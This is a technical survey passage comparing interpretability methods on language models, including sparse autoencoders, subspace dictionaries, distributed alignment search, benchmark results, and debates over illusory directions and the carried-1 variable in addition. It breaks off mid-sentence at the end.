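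Sparse autoencoders of five designs were trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 latents active at a time, and only those that explained more than 85% of the variance were kept. For each manifold, latents were added one at a time, most useful first, to measure how well they rebuilt it. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions, so the dictionaries were diluting the manifolds rather than capturing them. On the manifold for years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. On the manifold for days, different latents responded most strongly to different days.

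Dictionaries trained from different seeds also disagree because a circle can be cut into arcs in many equally good ways, so two dictionaries can cover it with different directions.

However, a dictionary with a separate latent for each day may not be a distortion. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the apparent circle of days is seven separate states. They moved the hidden vector for a day around the circle at constant speed in layer 2 of Llama-3.1 8B. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. The same movement in layer 28, close to the output, had a smoother effect, which could explain why earlier experiments suggested a continuous circle.

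Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything the model might represent in the gaps between days:

- **Time of day.** Moving halfway to a neighbouring day changed the hour the model predicted in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.
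- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the vector towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc between the two days.
- **Ordinary text.** In excerpts from the web, the vectors for each day were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days by about the same amount. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the vectors formed seven clusters.

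They also cite Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. If so, a circle in the hidden vectors doesn't show that the model uses the circle to compute.

Seven points on a circle still span two dimensions, so DAS needs both. But seven latents cover seven points perfectly, which makes the case against dictionaries much weaker. This objection is easy to make for days because there are only seven of them. Colours and temperatures vary continuously, and Gupta and colleagues haven't tested those.

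### Dictionaries made of subspaces

If single directions are the problem, a dictionary could use subspaces instead. Dalili and Mahdavi's design, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA), divides its latents into groups. For a hidden vector h, each group j computes a short list of numbers

pⱼ = Eⱼh

and the dictionary keeps the s groups whose lists have the greatest length ||pⱼ||. It rebuilds the vector as the sum of Dⱼpⱼ over those groups. Numbers within an active group incur no sparsity penalty and can be negative, so a group of width two can represent an entire circle. A further penalty on the matrix DⱼEⱼ shrinks dimensions that a group doesn't need. In an idealised setting with one feature, Dalili and Mahdavi proved that the best solution uses a single group that spans the feature's subspace exactly.

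The difference is clearest for months. In a published dictionary for Mistral 7B, 77 latents responded selectively to the names of months, and 12 of them dominated different parts of the circle of months. In SASA, eight groups responded to the names and two dominated. The average vectors for the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order inside the leading group.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary designs on GPT-2 small. All four had 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active values per token. SASA's directions were divided into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active at a time.

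| Dictionary | Model predictions preserved | First-letter absorption | Concept-family absorption | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| Top-k over a batch | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

The fourth column extends the absorption test to ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and animals. The last column measures how well a written description of a latent or group predicts when that latent or group is active. SASA roughly halves absorption, but it loses 1.3% on the prediction score, compared with 0.3 to 0.4% for the others, and its groups are harder to describe.

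SASA reduces absorption, but not consistently. With 60 active numbers, the batch version of top-k had slightly less absorption than SASA on first letters (9.1% against 10.7%). The test on concept families gives SASA an advantage, because it scores a group of six directions against single latents. Matryoshka autoencoders came last on first letters here but had the least absorption in *SAEBench*, so rankings on this measure seem to depend heavily on the setup.

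On Mistral 7B, first-letter absorption was 25.9% with SASA and 66.1% with the published dictionary. SASA also reconstructed the hidden vectors slightly better. But the two differed in size, training data and number of active latents, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the design.

Dalili and Mahdavi did test whether the groups affect the model, but not with an interchange intervention. They used prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and measured the total probability of all seven days. Removing the weekday group's subspace from the vector for "Monday" lowered this probability from 90% to 45%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. In similar prompts that named an object instead of a day, adding the group's average vector raised the probability from 5% to 52%, and adding twice that vector raised it to 80%. These results show that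 the group influences whether the model names a day, but not that swapping the group's values from Monday to Thursday would make the model say "Thursday".

SASA could do worse than ordinary latents on some interchange tests. One of its groups in Mistral 7B responds to cities, countries and continents. If that group holds both the country and the continent of Paris, swapping the whole group would change both, which RAVEL penalises. A mask over individual coordinates wouldn't necessarily help, because the training objective doesn't align the coordinates with separate variables. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates within it. One could learn a DAS-style rotation within a group, but that would again use labels to learn directions.

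Other label-free methods also use multidimensional units. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines a dictionary by Fel and colleagues that also keeps the blocks with the largest norms, so a whole colour circle can activate as one unit. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) instead divide the entire hidden space into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible. They report that most of the subspaces are interpretable but the division is still too coarse.

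### Variables that are active on most tokens

Sparse dictionaries also rely on each concept being absent most of the time. But some variables are *dense*, meaning active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) applies the term to latents active on more than 10% of tokens. In the last layer of Gemma-2 2B, it found 114 latents that raise or lower the probability of next tokens starting with a particular letter. Of these, 21 were dense, a fifth of all the dense latents in that layer. These latents have a clear function, so density isn't always a sign of failed training.

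Dictionaries have trouble representing a dense variable with several dimensions. If the variable needs 16 active latents, a top-k dictionary that allows 64 has only 48 left for everything else, on nearly every token. A dictionary with an L1 penalty loses small values instead. In the earlier formula, a component of size c gets an activation of c − λ/2 or zero, whichever is larger. If λ is 0.5 and the variable's values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the activation is zero on a quarter of tokens and too small on the rest. DAS has no such threshold, so it can swap small values as accurately as large ones.

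Density probably explains little of the gap in MIB, though, because city attributes, carried digits and the positions of multiple-choice answers are all rare in ordinary text. Density could matter more for a variable that applies to nearly every token, such as the language of the text.

### Whether a mask can put the pieces together

A learned mask can select any number of latents, so splitting a variable among several of them doesn't by itself make a swap fail. Suppose a dictionary has seven latents, each pointing at one day on the circle. If the mask selects all seven, the swap turns Tuesday off and Saturday on, which changes both dimensions at once and gives the same result as DAS with k = 2. The test also requires fewer than the 32 latents needed for 10% error, because in the nearest-day example the model answers correctly as long as the vector is within about 26 degrees of the correct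 day.

The mask can still miss some pieces, because finding them all is hard when there are many and the training set is as small as the one for MIB's simple multiple-choice task. The pieces can also carry information besides the variable. If the latent for a decade also carries something about that decade's politics, swapping it changes both. This second problem arises because the latent mixes concepts, as in absorption, not because the variable has several dimensions.

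Dalili and Mahdavi have some evidence on how much the number of latents matters. They picked latents that detect a family of concepts, such as days, and trained a classifier to identify which member of the family was present from the latents' activations. The classifier was right 86% of the time with one SASA group of width six, and 69% with six latents from the best ordinary dictionary. With 24 directions each, accuracy rose to 95% for SASA and 87% for the ordinary dictionary, which narrowed the gap from 17 percentage points to 8. However, the classifier only reads the variable from the latents, which is easier than changing it.

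Shafran and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether variables occupy several dimensions. They ran a mixture of factor analyzers on MIB with the same kind of mask as for SAE latents. On Gemma-2, they also tried a version in which the mask could select only the centres of the mixture's regions, not the directions inside them.

| Variable (Gemma-2) | SAE latents | Mixture | Mixture, centres only | Masked neurons | DAS |
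|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 72 | 86 | 86 | 70 | 84 |
| Language | 59 | 64 | 64 | 58 | 70 |
| Country | 56 | 60 | 59 | 65 | 68 |
| Answer position | 65 | 80 | 39 | 82 | 92 |

For city attributes, the directions inside the regions made no difference. The regions' centres alone beat SAE latents on all three attributes and matched DAS on continent. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dictionaries fail on cities because they split subspaces, since dividing the space into regions is about the crudest way to split it.

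For answer position, the directions inside the regions were essential, as the dimensional argument predicts. But the centres capture the largest differences between vectors, so they would also miss the position if it were just a small component. The full mixture still scored 12 points below DAS on this variable in Gemma-2 and 21 points below it in Llama-3.1, and it scored below masked neurons in both models. Giving an unsupervised method subspaces did not close the largest gap in the benchmark.

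The mixture's 15-point lead over SAE latents on answer position in Gemma-2 may also come partly from more relevant training data. Shafran and colleagues fitted their large mixtures to general text, but for MIB they trained on the benchmark's own training prompts. The SAEs were trained only on general text.

The widths of the DAS subspaces are weak evidence that the variables occupy many dimensions. Four answer positions span at most three dimensions if the model represents them the same way in every question, but the DAS subspace for them had 16. The subspace for city attributes in Llama-3.1 8B had 512, although six continents span at most five. Researchers choose these widths, and a wide subspace may be easier to train.

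Varying the subspace's width, k, would be a better test, but MIB's headline scores use only one width per variable. If the dimensional argument is right, accuracy on answer position should be poor at k = 1, rise until about k = 3 and then level off. If one dimension did as well as three, the argument would fail for that variable. If accuracy kept rising far beyond three, that would mean either that the model represents the position differently in different questions or that DAS is using the extra dimensions to fit the test. Similarly, the improvements that Arad and colleagues report for non-linear mappings trained with labels could come from curved variables or from greater freedom to fit.

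## The case that supervised search has more freedom to fit the test

DAS may score higher without having found better features. Training adjusts its subspace to produce the answers that the test counts as correct, and it can choose from a continuous range of subspaces, while a mask can only select existing features. DAS might therefore build a way of steering the model instead of finding the variable that the model uses. Control experiments show that this can happen to some extent. But it probably isn't the main reason for the gap in scores, because DAS also works on new questions and fails in places where the model doesn't seem to hold the variable.

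### What each method can adjust

Masks and DAS are trained on the same labels, so both methods optimise what the test measures. They differ in how much training can change.

Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) numbers. The k directions have kd coordinates in total. Keeping the directions at length 1 and at right angles to each other removes k(k + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. Rotations within the subspace don't affect the swap, which removes another k(k − 1)/2, for a total of k². In the earlier two-neuron example, with d = 2 and k = 1, the one remaining number is the angle of the direction.

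A mask has one on-off setting per feature. Hidden vectors in Gemma-2 2B have 2,304 entries, so a mask over neurons has 2,304 settings. A mask over a dictionary of a common size has 16,384, one for each latent. The table compares these counts with those for DAS at the widths used in MIB.

| Variable | Width (k) | Numbers DAS can adjust | Multiple of the neuron mask | Multiple of the latent mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
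| Answer position | 16 | 36,608 | 16 | 2.2 |
| City attribute | 288 | 580,608 | 252 | 35 |
| Answer letter | 1,152 | 1,327,104 | 576 | 81 |

The gap doesn't grow with these counts. In Gemma-2, DAS leads the latents by 26 points on answer position, where it has about twice as many numbers to adjust, but by only 8 to 11 points on city attributes, where it has 35 times as many. A mask over latents has seven times as many choices as a mask over neurons but scores no better.

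So counting alone can't support the sceptical case, which also needs an example of something a freely chosen direction can do that a set of existing features can't.

### A direction the model doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give such an example. Their toy network turns an input x into three neurons with values (x, 0, x), then computes

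output = 0 × neuron 1 + 2 × neuron 2 + 1 × neuron 3

so the output equals the input. Neuron 3 carries the signal. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and Makelov and colleagues call it *causally disconnected*. Neuron 2 is *dormant*: it would affect the output, but it is zero on every input.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A successful swap should change the output from 1 to 5.

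| What the intervention swaps | Neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row shows the illusion. The swap takes the difference between the two inputs from neuron 1 and writes half of it to neuron 2, where it counts double. This makes the output exactly right, even though the swap doesn't change the neuron that carries the signal. DAS can find this swap because it can use the diagonal direction. A mask over neurons can't, because selecting neurons 1 and 2 leaves the output at 1.

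The trick works for every pair of inputs, so testing on new inputs wouldn't expose it.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John going to the store. They trained DAS to find a single direction for the order of the two names, once in the residual stream and once in the same layer's *MLP*. The MLP computes 3,072 activations from the hidden vector and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are therefore disconnected, with no effect on anything later. Earlier work had also found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

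The "used part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that has no effect on later computation. For the residual stream, this means the part read by three attention heads that copy the right name to the output. In the log-odds column, 0% means no change and 100% means the log-odds between the names average zero.

| What the intervention swaps | Shift in log odds | Answers changed |
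|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its used part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its used part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, swapping the activation along one direction moves the log odds almost halfway, while swapping the entire activation moves them slightly the wrong way. Most of the effect also disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, as in the toy network. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so the direction isn't overfit to particular sentences. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

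The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect, and they consider it a real success for DAS. It is also close to the direction that the three name-copying heads are most sensitive to (cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because everything computed for a token must pass through it, and they found no direction there that all later components ignore. This matters here because comparisons between DAS and dictionaries have mostly used the residual stream.

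### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". They argue that hidden vectors naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next step, so a good direction for a variable will often include some of that variation.

To show this, they apply the same check to neuron 3 in the toy network. The output weights map part of its direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), to zero, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect survives, so neuron 3 would fail the check even though it is the one neuron that plainly carries the signal.

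This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length, but the code for the original experiments rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling makes the loss even larger, but the calculation shows the opposite, with the neurons becoming (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output returning to 5. However, rescaling also restores the diagonal direction's effect, because in a network with a single output, the part of every direction that affects the output lies along the same line. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works, which leaves only the evidence from GPT-2.

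Their second argument is that the 4.2% interchange accuracy is so low that DAS failed to find the variable in the MLP. In their own replication, DAS reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually share a signal, so a single one that moves the log odds halfway is significant even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. That is a fair point about how to study a mechanism, but MIB scores interchange accuracy, and the illusory direction scores close to zero on that measure.

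The third argument concerns a separate experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL to change, for example, the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The directions often worked, and the effect vanished without their disconnected parts. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. It only had to produce a known answer, so its success is weak evidence about how DAS performs with many training pairs and separate test pairs.

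The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the toy network has no single correct description, because rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal direction take the role of neuron 3. Geiger also co-authored the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

### Whether the swap leaves the model's normal range

In the toy network, no input produces the vector (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. Before the swap, the MLP's output gave the name-copying heads little information about which name came first. Afterwards, it gave a strong signal in the opposite direction, outside the model's normal range.

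A subspace can be legitimate even if its swaps produce unusual vectors. The legitimate swap of neuron 3 produces (1, 0, 5), which, like (3, 2, 1), no input produces. Ordinary vectors in this network have the form (x, 0, x), and (1, 0, 5) is farther from the nearest one than (3, 2, 1) is, at a distance of 2.83 compared with 2.45.

Interventions in RAVEL and MIB unavoidably produce unusual vectors, because no ordinary input describes a city in both Japan and Europe. Masks over neurons and latents produce unusual vectors too. A swap that gives a single feature a value it never normally takes, as with neuron 2, would be a better warning sign, but detecting one requires knowing which features to check.

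### Nonsense labels

If DAS can join a direction that varies with the input to an unrelated direction that changes the output, it should also be able to learn associations that the model can't have. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested this on 29 English grammar tasks, with Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method had to find one direction in the residual stream where swapping values would change the continuation. DAS had 400 training examples per task, and the test used 100 others.

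For the control, Arora and colleagues replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give". A swap that would normally turn "he" into "she" now had to turn "dog" into "give". These words have nothing to do with gender, so any effect must come from the method's freedom to fit the test. They defined *selectivity* as the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control. The table gives average results for the largest model, measured as shifts in log odds.

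| Method | Effect on the real task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has almost three times the effect of the linear probe on the real tasks, but correcting for the control removes about three quarters of that effect and leaves DAS with a lower score than the probe. The correction can raise the probe's score because the probe's direction sometimes pushes the nonsense answer the wrong way. DAS was still slightly more selective than the probe in the three smallest models, but less selective in all the others. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

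This is the best evidence for the sceptical case, and it weakens the argument that the residual stream is safe. A direction that turns "dog" into "give" has to pick up gender or number from one part of the hidden vector and write to another part that favours an unrelated word. The diagonal direction in the toy network works the same way, and here DAS found such a direction in the residual stream.

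There are three reasons not to apply the result directly to the gap with dictionaries:

- **The measure.** Log odds reward ever larger pushes, while interchange accuracy stops rising once the answer changes. The training objective already makes DAS exaggerate, as Tanyel and Ayvaz showed, so log odds make its freedom look more useful than accuracy would.
- **The subtraction.** It assumes that freedom adds as much on the real task as on the control. If the model already has a good direction for number, DAS may have little need to build an artificial one.
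- **The comparison.** Arora and colleagues didn't include sparse autoencoders. A mask would probably do worse on the nonsense labels than DAS, since it would need latents that respond to number and happen to favour "give" over "dog". But with thousands of latents to choose from, it might not score zero.

The grammar tasks also require only that the answer change. RAVEL and MIB penalise swaps that change the wrong attribute, which rules out many artificial directions but not all. DAS could in principle learn a direction that has an effect only when the prompt asks for the right attribute.

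### What happens without the linear limit

DAS can only rotate the hidden vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map from hidden vectors to features could have any shape, provided that it is reversible. They proved that some such map then aligns any network perfectly with any proposed account of the task, under five conditions:

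- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts of finite length.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden vectors, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden vector that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the variables of the proposed account.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose the map gives "Paris is in the country of" the code (France, 17) and a sentence about Tokyo the code (Japan, 42), where the second number only identifies the input. Replacing France with Japan in the first code gives (Japan, 17), which no real input has. The map can therefore turn this code back into any hidden vector that makes the model output "Japan". If the prompt about Paris's continent has the code (France, 18), the map can turn (Japan, 18) into a vector that makes the model still output "Europe". The map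 works like a lookup table, so its success is not evidence of how the model represents countries.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such maps in practice. In a small untrained network, a non-linear map reached over 80% interchange accuracy on a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal. On the sentences with two names, the maps reached nearly 100% in Pythia models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes the model can do the task and these models can't.

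The same experiments give some support to DAS. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a large non-linear map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps followed the model's own accuracy much more closely and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. If a rotation could fit anything, it should have worked on the untrained model too. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that the maps may also learn part of the task.

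Arora and colleagues did find that DAS had some effect on a newly initialised model. The two results are compatible, because a shift in log odds can be too small to produce the right answers.

The non-linear maps had low accuracy when the test used different names from the training set. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest giving generalisation more weight when judging these methods. A generalisation test would detect a lookup table, but it wouldn't detect the illusion in GPT-2's MLP, which persisted when the names changed.

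### Non-linear variants on the benchmark

The problem arose in practice with the two non-linear variants of DAS in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. One passes the features through tanh, which squashes large values into the range −1 to 1. The other adds a small neural network before the tanh. Arad and colleagues, who organised the task, report these results for Llama-3.1, again as averages over layers with the best layer in brackets.

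| Features swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked SAE latents | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) | 58 (65) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 77 (91) |
| DAS with tanh | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | not entered |
| DAS with network and tanh | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | 81 (94) |

On city attributes, the new variants score 8 to 12 points higher than DAS in the layer averages, and DAS leads the latents by about the same margin. If the variants beat DAS because they have more freedom to fit the test, DAS could beat the latents for the same reason.

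Arad and colleagues warn against reading the gains as proof of better features. They write that non-linear methods are so expressive that they could find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. They ask for more controls to show that the variable comes from the model and wasn't learned by the method itself.

Two details suggest that expressiveness doesn't explain the whole gain. The simpler variant did as well as the one with a neural network, although it is much less flexible. Arad and colleagues also describe the added network as active only during training. If the final swap is an ordinary linear one, the network can't be acting as a lookup table at test time, and the gain may come from training a better subspace. Plain DAS would then have fallen short of what a linear subspace can do, which is plausible because Mueller and colleagues didn't search its settings exhaustively.

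More freedom didn't help everywhere. On the carried 1 in Llama-3.1, the tanh variant averaged 53% and DAS 54%.

### Evidence that the search has limits

MIB's simple multiple-choice task has only 110 training questions, from which Mueller and colleagues make about 300 training pairs. When the variable is answer position, the right output is always one of four letters, so each pair supplies at most two bits of information, or about 600 bits in total. That is far too little to determine the 36,608 numbers in the subspace for Gemma-2, so many subspaces must fit the training pairs. Yet DAS scored 93% on new questions at the best layer, when it should have done badly if it had merely picked a subspace that memorised the training pairs.

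This rules out memorisation but not every artificial solution. The test questions have the same format as the training questions, and the illusory direction in GPT-2 generalised too.

The failures of DAS are more informative, because a method that could fit anything wouldn't fail. Wu and colleagues used DAS to trace where GPT-2 small works out which name comes first. A single direction in the last token's 768-entry hidden vector reached about 70% accuracy after one layer. One layer earlier, they joined the vectors of the 16 preceding tokens into one long vector and searched that for a direction. This gave DAS 12,287 numbers to adjust instead of 767, but it reached only 3%. It also scored about 0% when it searched each attention head of the successful layer separately. So freedom seems to help much less than searching where the variable is stored.

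Results from other methods also limit the sceptical case. Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analyzers matched DAS on continents in Gemma-2, although it found its directions without using the test's answers. A high score on that variable evidently doesn't require a supervised search for directions. Muratore and Mathis's method is weaker evidence against the sceptical case, because it adjusts a subspace according to the model's output and so has the same freedom as DAS to build artificial directions.

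Answer position remains the hardest case to judge, because the mixture fell well short of DAS and either better features or a better fit to the test could explain the difference. Training DAS and masked latents on the same nonsense labels for this task would help distinguish these explanations. If DAS learned to turn the second option into "dog" and the third into "give" almost as well as it learns the real letters, and the latents couldn't, much of its lead would have to come from its freedom to fit the test. If both failed, its lead would be much harder to explain that way.

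## The case that benchmarks ask for human variables, not the model's own

A dictionary may score badly because the benchmark tests for a variable the model doesn't use. Researchers choose the causal variable, write the counterfactual labels for it and train DAS on those labels. If the model solves the task some other way, a dictionary that correctly listed the quantities it uses would still fail. This may well have happened with the carried 1 in addition, one of the variables in MIB. But this is a weak explanation of the whole gap, because DAS's lead is largest on the position of the right answer, a variable that there is good evidence models have.

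Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's concepts may have little to do with those a person would use on the same task. They also find it unsurprising that DAS does best, since it is the only method in their comparison that learns its features from the proposed causal model.

A *native variable* here is a quantity that the model computes and uses, whether or not people have a name for it. As with splitting and absorption, a mask can combine several native variables into one human variable, but it can't divide one native variable into two human variables.

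### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They sort published results by whether the researcher names the concept before or after using the dictionary. In their view, dictionaries do poorly when the researcher names the concept first, and well when the task is to find out which concepts matter.

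The negative evidence on sparse dictionaries comes from detecting and steering concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Those that used sparse autoencoder latents did no better than those that used Gemma-2 9B's hidden vectors directly. AxBench (2025), a benchmark covering 500 concepts, found that four simpler methods detected concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning also steered the model better than the autoencoder did.

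The positive evidence includes a study of news headlines in which Movva and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts, kept the latents that predicted a headline's engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting did, and human raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of sparse autoencoders to study how a model adds 36 and 59. The active features included one for a last digit of 5 and one for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50. These features combine to produce 95.

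Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable latent does less harm in discovery. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label the headlines directly and test the idea without using the latent again. In detection and steering, the latent's errors directly affect the result.

This is a good argument for using dictionaries, but it explains less of the gap with DAS than it seems to. DAS can't search for unnamed concepts, so the positive results aren't a comparison of the two methods. In the headline study, a concept can predict clicks without any model using it, so that study isn't about a model's computation. Peng and colleagues also attribute the poor detection results partly to information lost in reconstruction, which would hurt a dictionary on the model's own variables too.

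The addition example is more relevant because it suggests how a model could add without carrying. Suppose one part of the model estimates that 36 + 59 is about 92, and another computes the last digit, 5. The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can get the answer without determining whether 6 + 9 exceeds 9.

### The carried 1

MIB's account of two-digit addition is the method people learn at school. The carry is 1 if the ones digits sum to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The last digit of that sum is the last digit of the answer, and the two tens digits plus the carry give the remaining digits.

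To test this account, Mueller and colleagues might take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The base has a carry and the source doesn't, so replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Half of their test pairs are random. In the other half, the source differs in the carry but shares the tens digits and the last digit of the answer. For example, the base might be 17 + 75 = 92 and the source 11 + 71 = 82. Without its carry, 17 + 75 should also give 82. Since this is the source's own answer, such pairs can't distinguish the carry from several other quantities:

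| What the swapped features hold | 17 + 25, with source 30 + 47 | 17 + 75, with source 11 + 71 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry (the expected answer) | 32 | 82 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 37 | 82 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 72 | 82 |
| The whole answer | 77 | 82 |

The second row shows how a model could add much as people do and still fail the test. Suppose it stores the sum of the ones digits as a single quantity, and reads both the carry and the last digit of the answer from it. Replacing a stored 12 with 7 then changes the answer from 42 to 37. This is correct for this model, but MIB would count it as an error.

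These are the interchange accuracies at each method's best layer, including the tanh variant of DAS that Arad and colleagues report:

| Features swapped | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 35 | 65 |
| DAS with tanh | not entered | 65 |
| Masked neurons | 43 | 58 |
| Masked principal components | 44 | 56 |
| Masked SAE latents | 44 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 35 | 45 |

An intervention with no effect would get about half of the random pairs right, because two random sums often have the same carry, but it would get none of the other pairs right. If the two kinds of pairs count equally, it would score about 25%.

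In Gemma-2, the latents beat DAS by 9 points, but this is not clear evidence that features learned without labels work better. Masked neurons and principal components did about as well as the latents, and Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma-2 results to be at chance.

DAS scores 10 points higher than the latents in Llama-3.1, but it doesn't seem to have found the carry there either. Its success came from the specially chosen pairs, and Mueller and colleagues describe the result on random pairs as a "total failure". They think DAS probably found the tens digit of the answer, but the sum of the ones digits could produce the same pattern.

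None of these methods found the carried 1, even with about 30,000 training examples, so their scores are poor evidence about which method is better at finding variables.

### Why the methods failed

The models may have no carry variable. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and make answers that fit it more likely. Enough of these heuristics together can single out the right answer without computing a carry. If the models add this way, failing to find a carry variable is the correct result.

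*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives some evidence that a carry does exist. It swapped the neurons responsible for the last digit of a sum and checked whether the tens digit also changed, for example giving 582 instead of 572. It concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry, in which case an intervention on the digits could miss it.

Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the models may encode the carry non-linearly. The tanh variant's results are weak evidence against this, since it beat DAS on city attributes but not on the carry. But other non-linear methods might still succeed there.

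*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that the model instead computes a continuous "carry potential" and later rounds it down to a whole number. For two-digit addition, this would be the sum of the ones digits divided by 10. It is 1.2 for 17 + 25 and 0.7 for 30 + 47, which round down to 1 and 0. A continuous variable alone wouldn't make DAS fail, because swapping 1.2 for 0.7 would still remove the carry. But if the model also reads the last digit from the potential, the swap changes that digit too, and the result is again 37 instead of 32.

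Tokenization probably explains some of the difference between the two models. Llama-3.1 reads "17" as one token, while Gemma-2 reads each digit separately. Gemma-2 also has to write the 4 of 42 before the 2, so it needs to account for any carry before it writes the last digit. MIB swaps features only at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, so it might miss a carry computed elsewhere. But this doesn't explain the failure in Llama-3.1.

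*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also tried swapping a learned carry subspace of several dimensions and found no support for a simple causal account. It warns that a null result doesn't show that the network lacks information about the carry.

### Finding a carry the model doesn't use

A slightly more flexible version of DAS does appear to find the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give good reasons to think the model doesn't use what it finds. With a single direction r of length 1, the DAS formula given earlier becomes

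h′ = h + ⟨r, s − h⟩ r

where the angle brackets mean the dot product. Sutter and colleagues rotated the hidden vector as usual, but then applied an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates before swapping one of them. This gives

h′ = h + ⟨r, s − h⟩ w

where w can point in a different direction from r, as long as ⟨r, w⟩ = 1. The method can therefore read from a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and write to a direction that changes the answer by 10. The model doesn't need to connect the two.

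Ordinary DAS with one direction couldn't reliably align the carry, but the more flexible version reached at least 96.6% accuracy at layer 20. Three further experiments suggest that this isn't the model's own carry:

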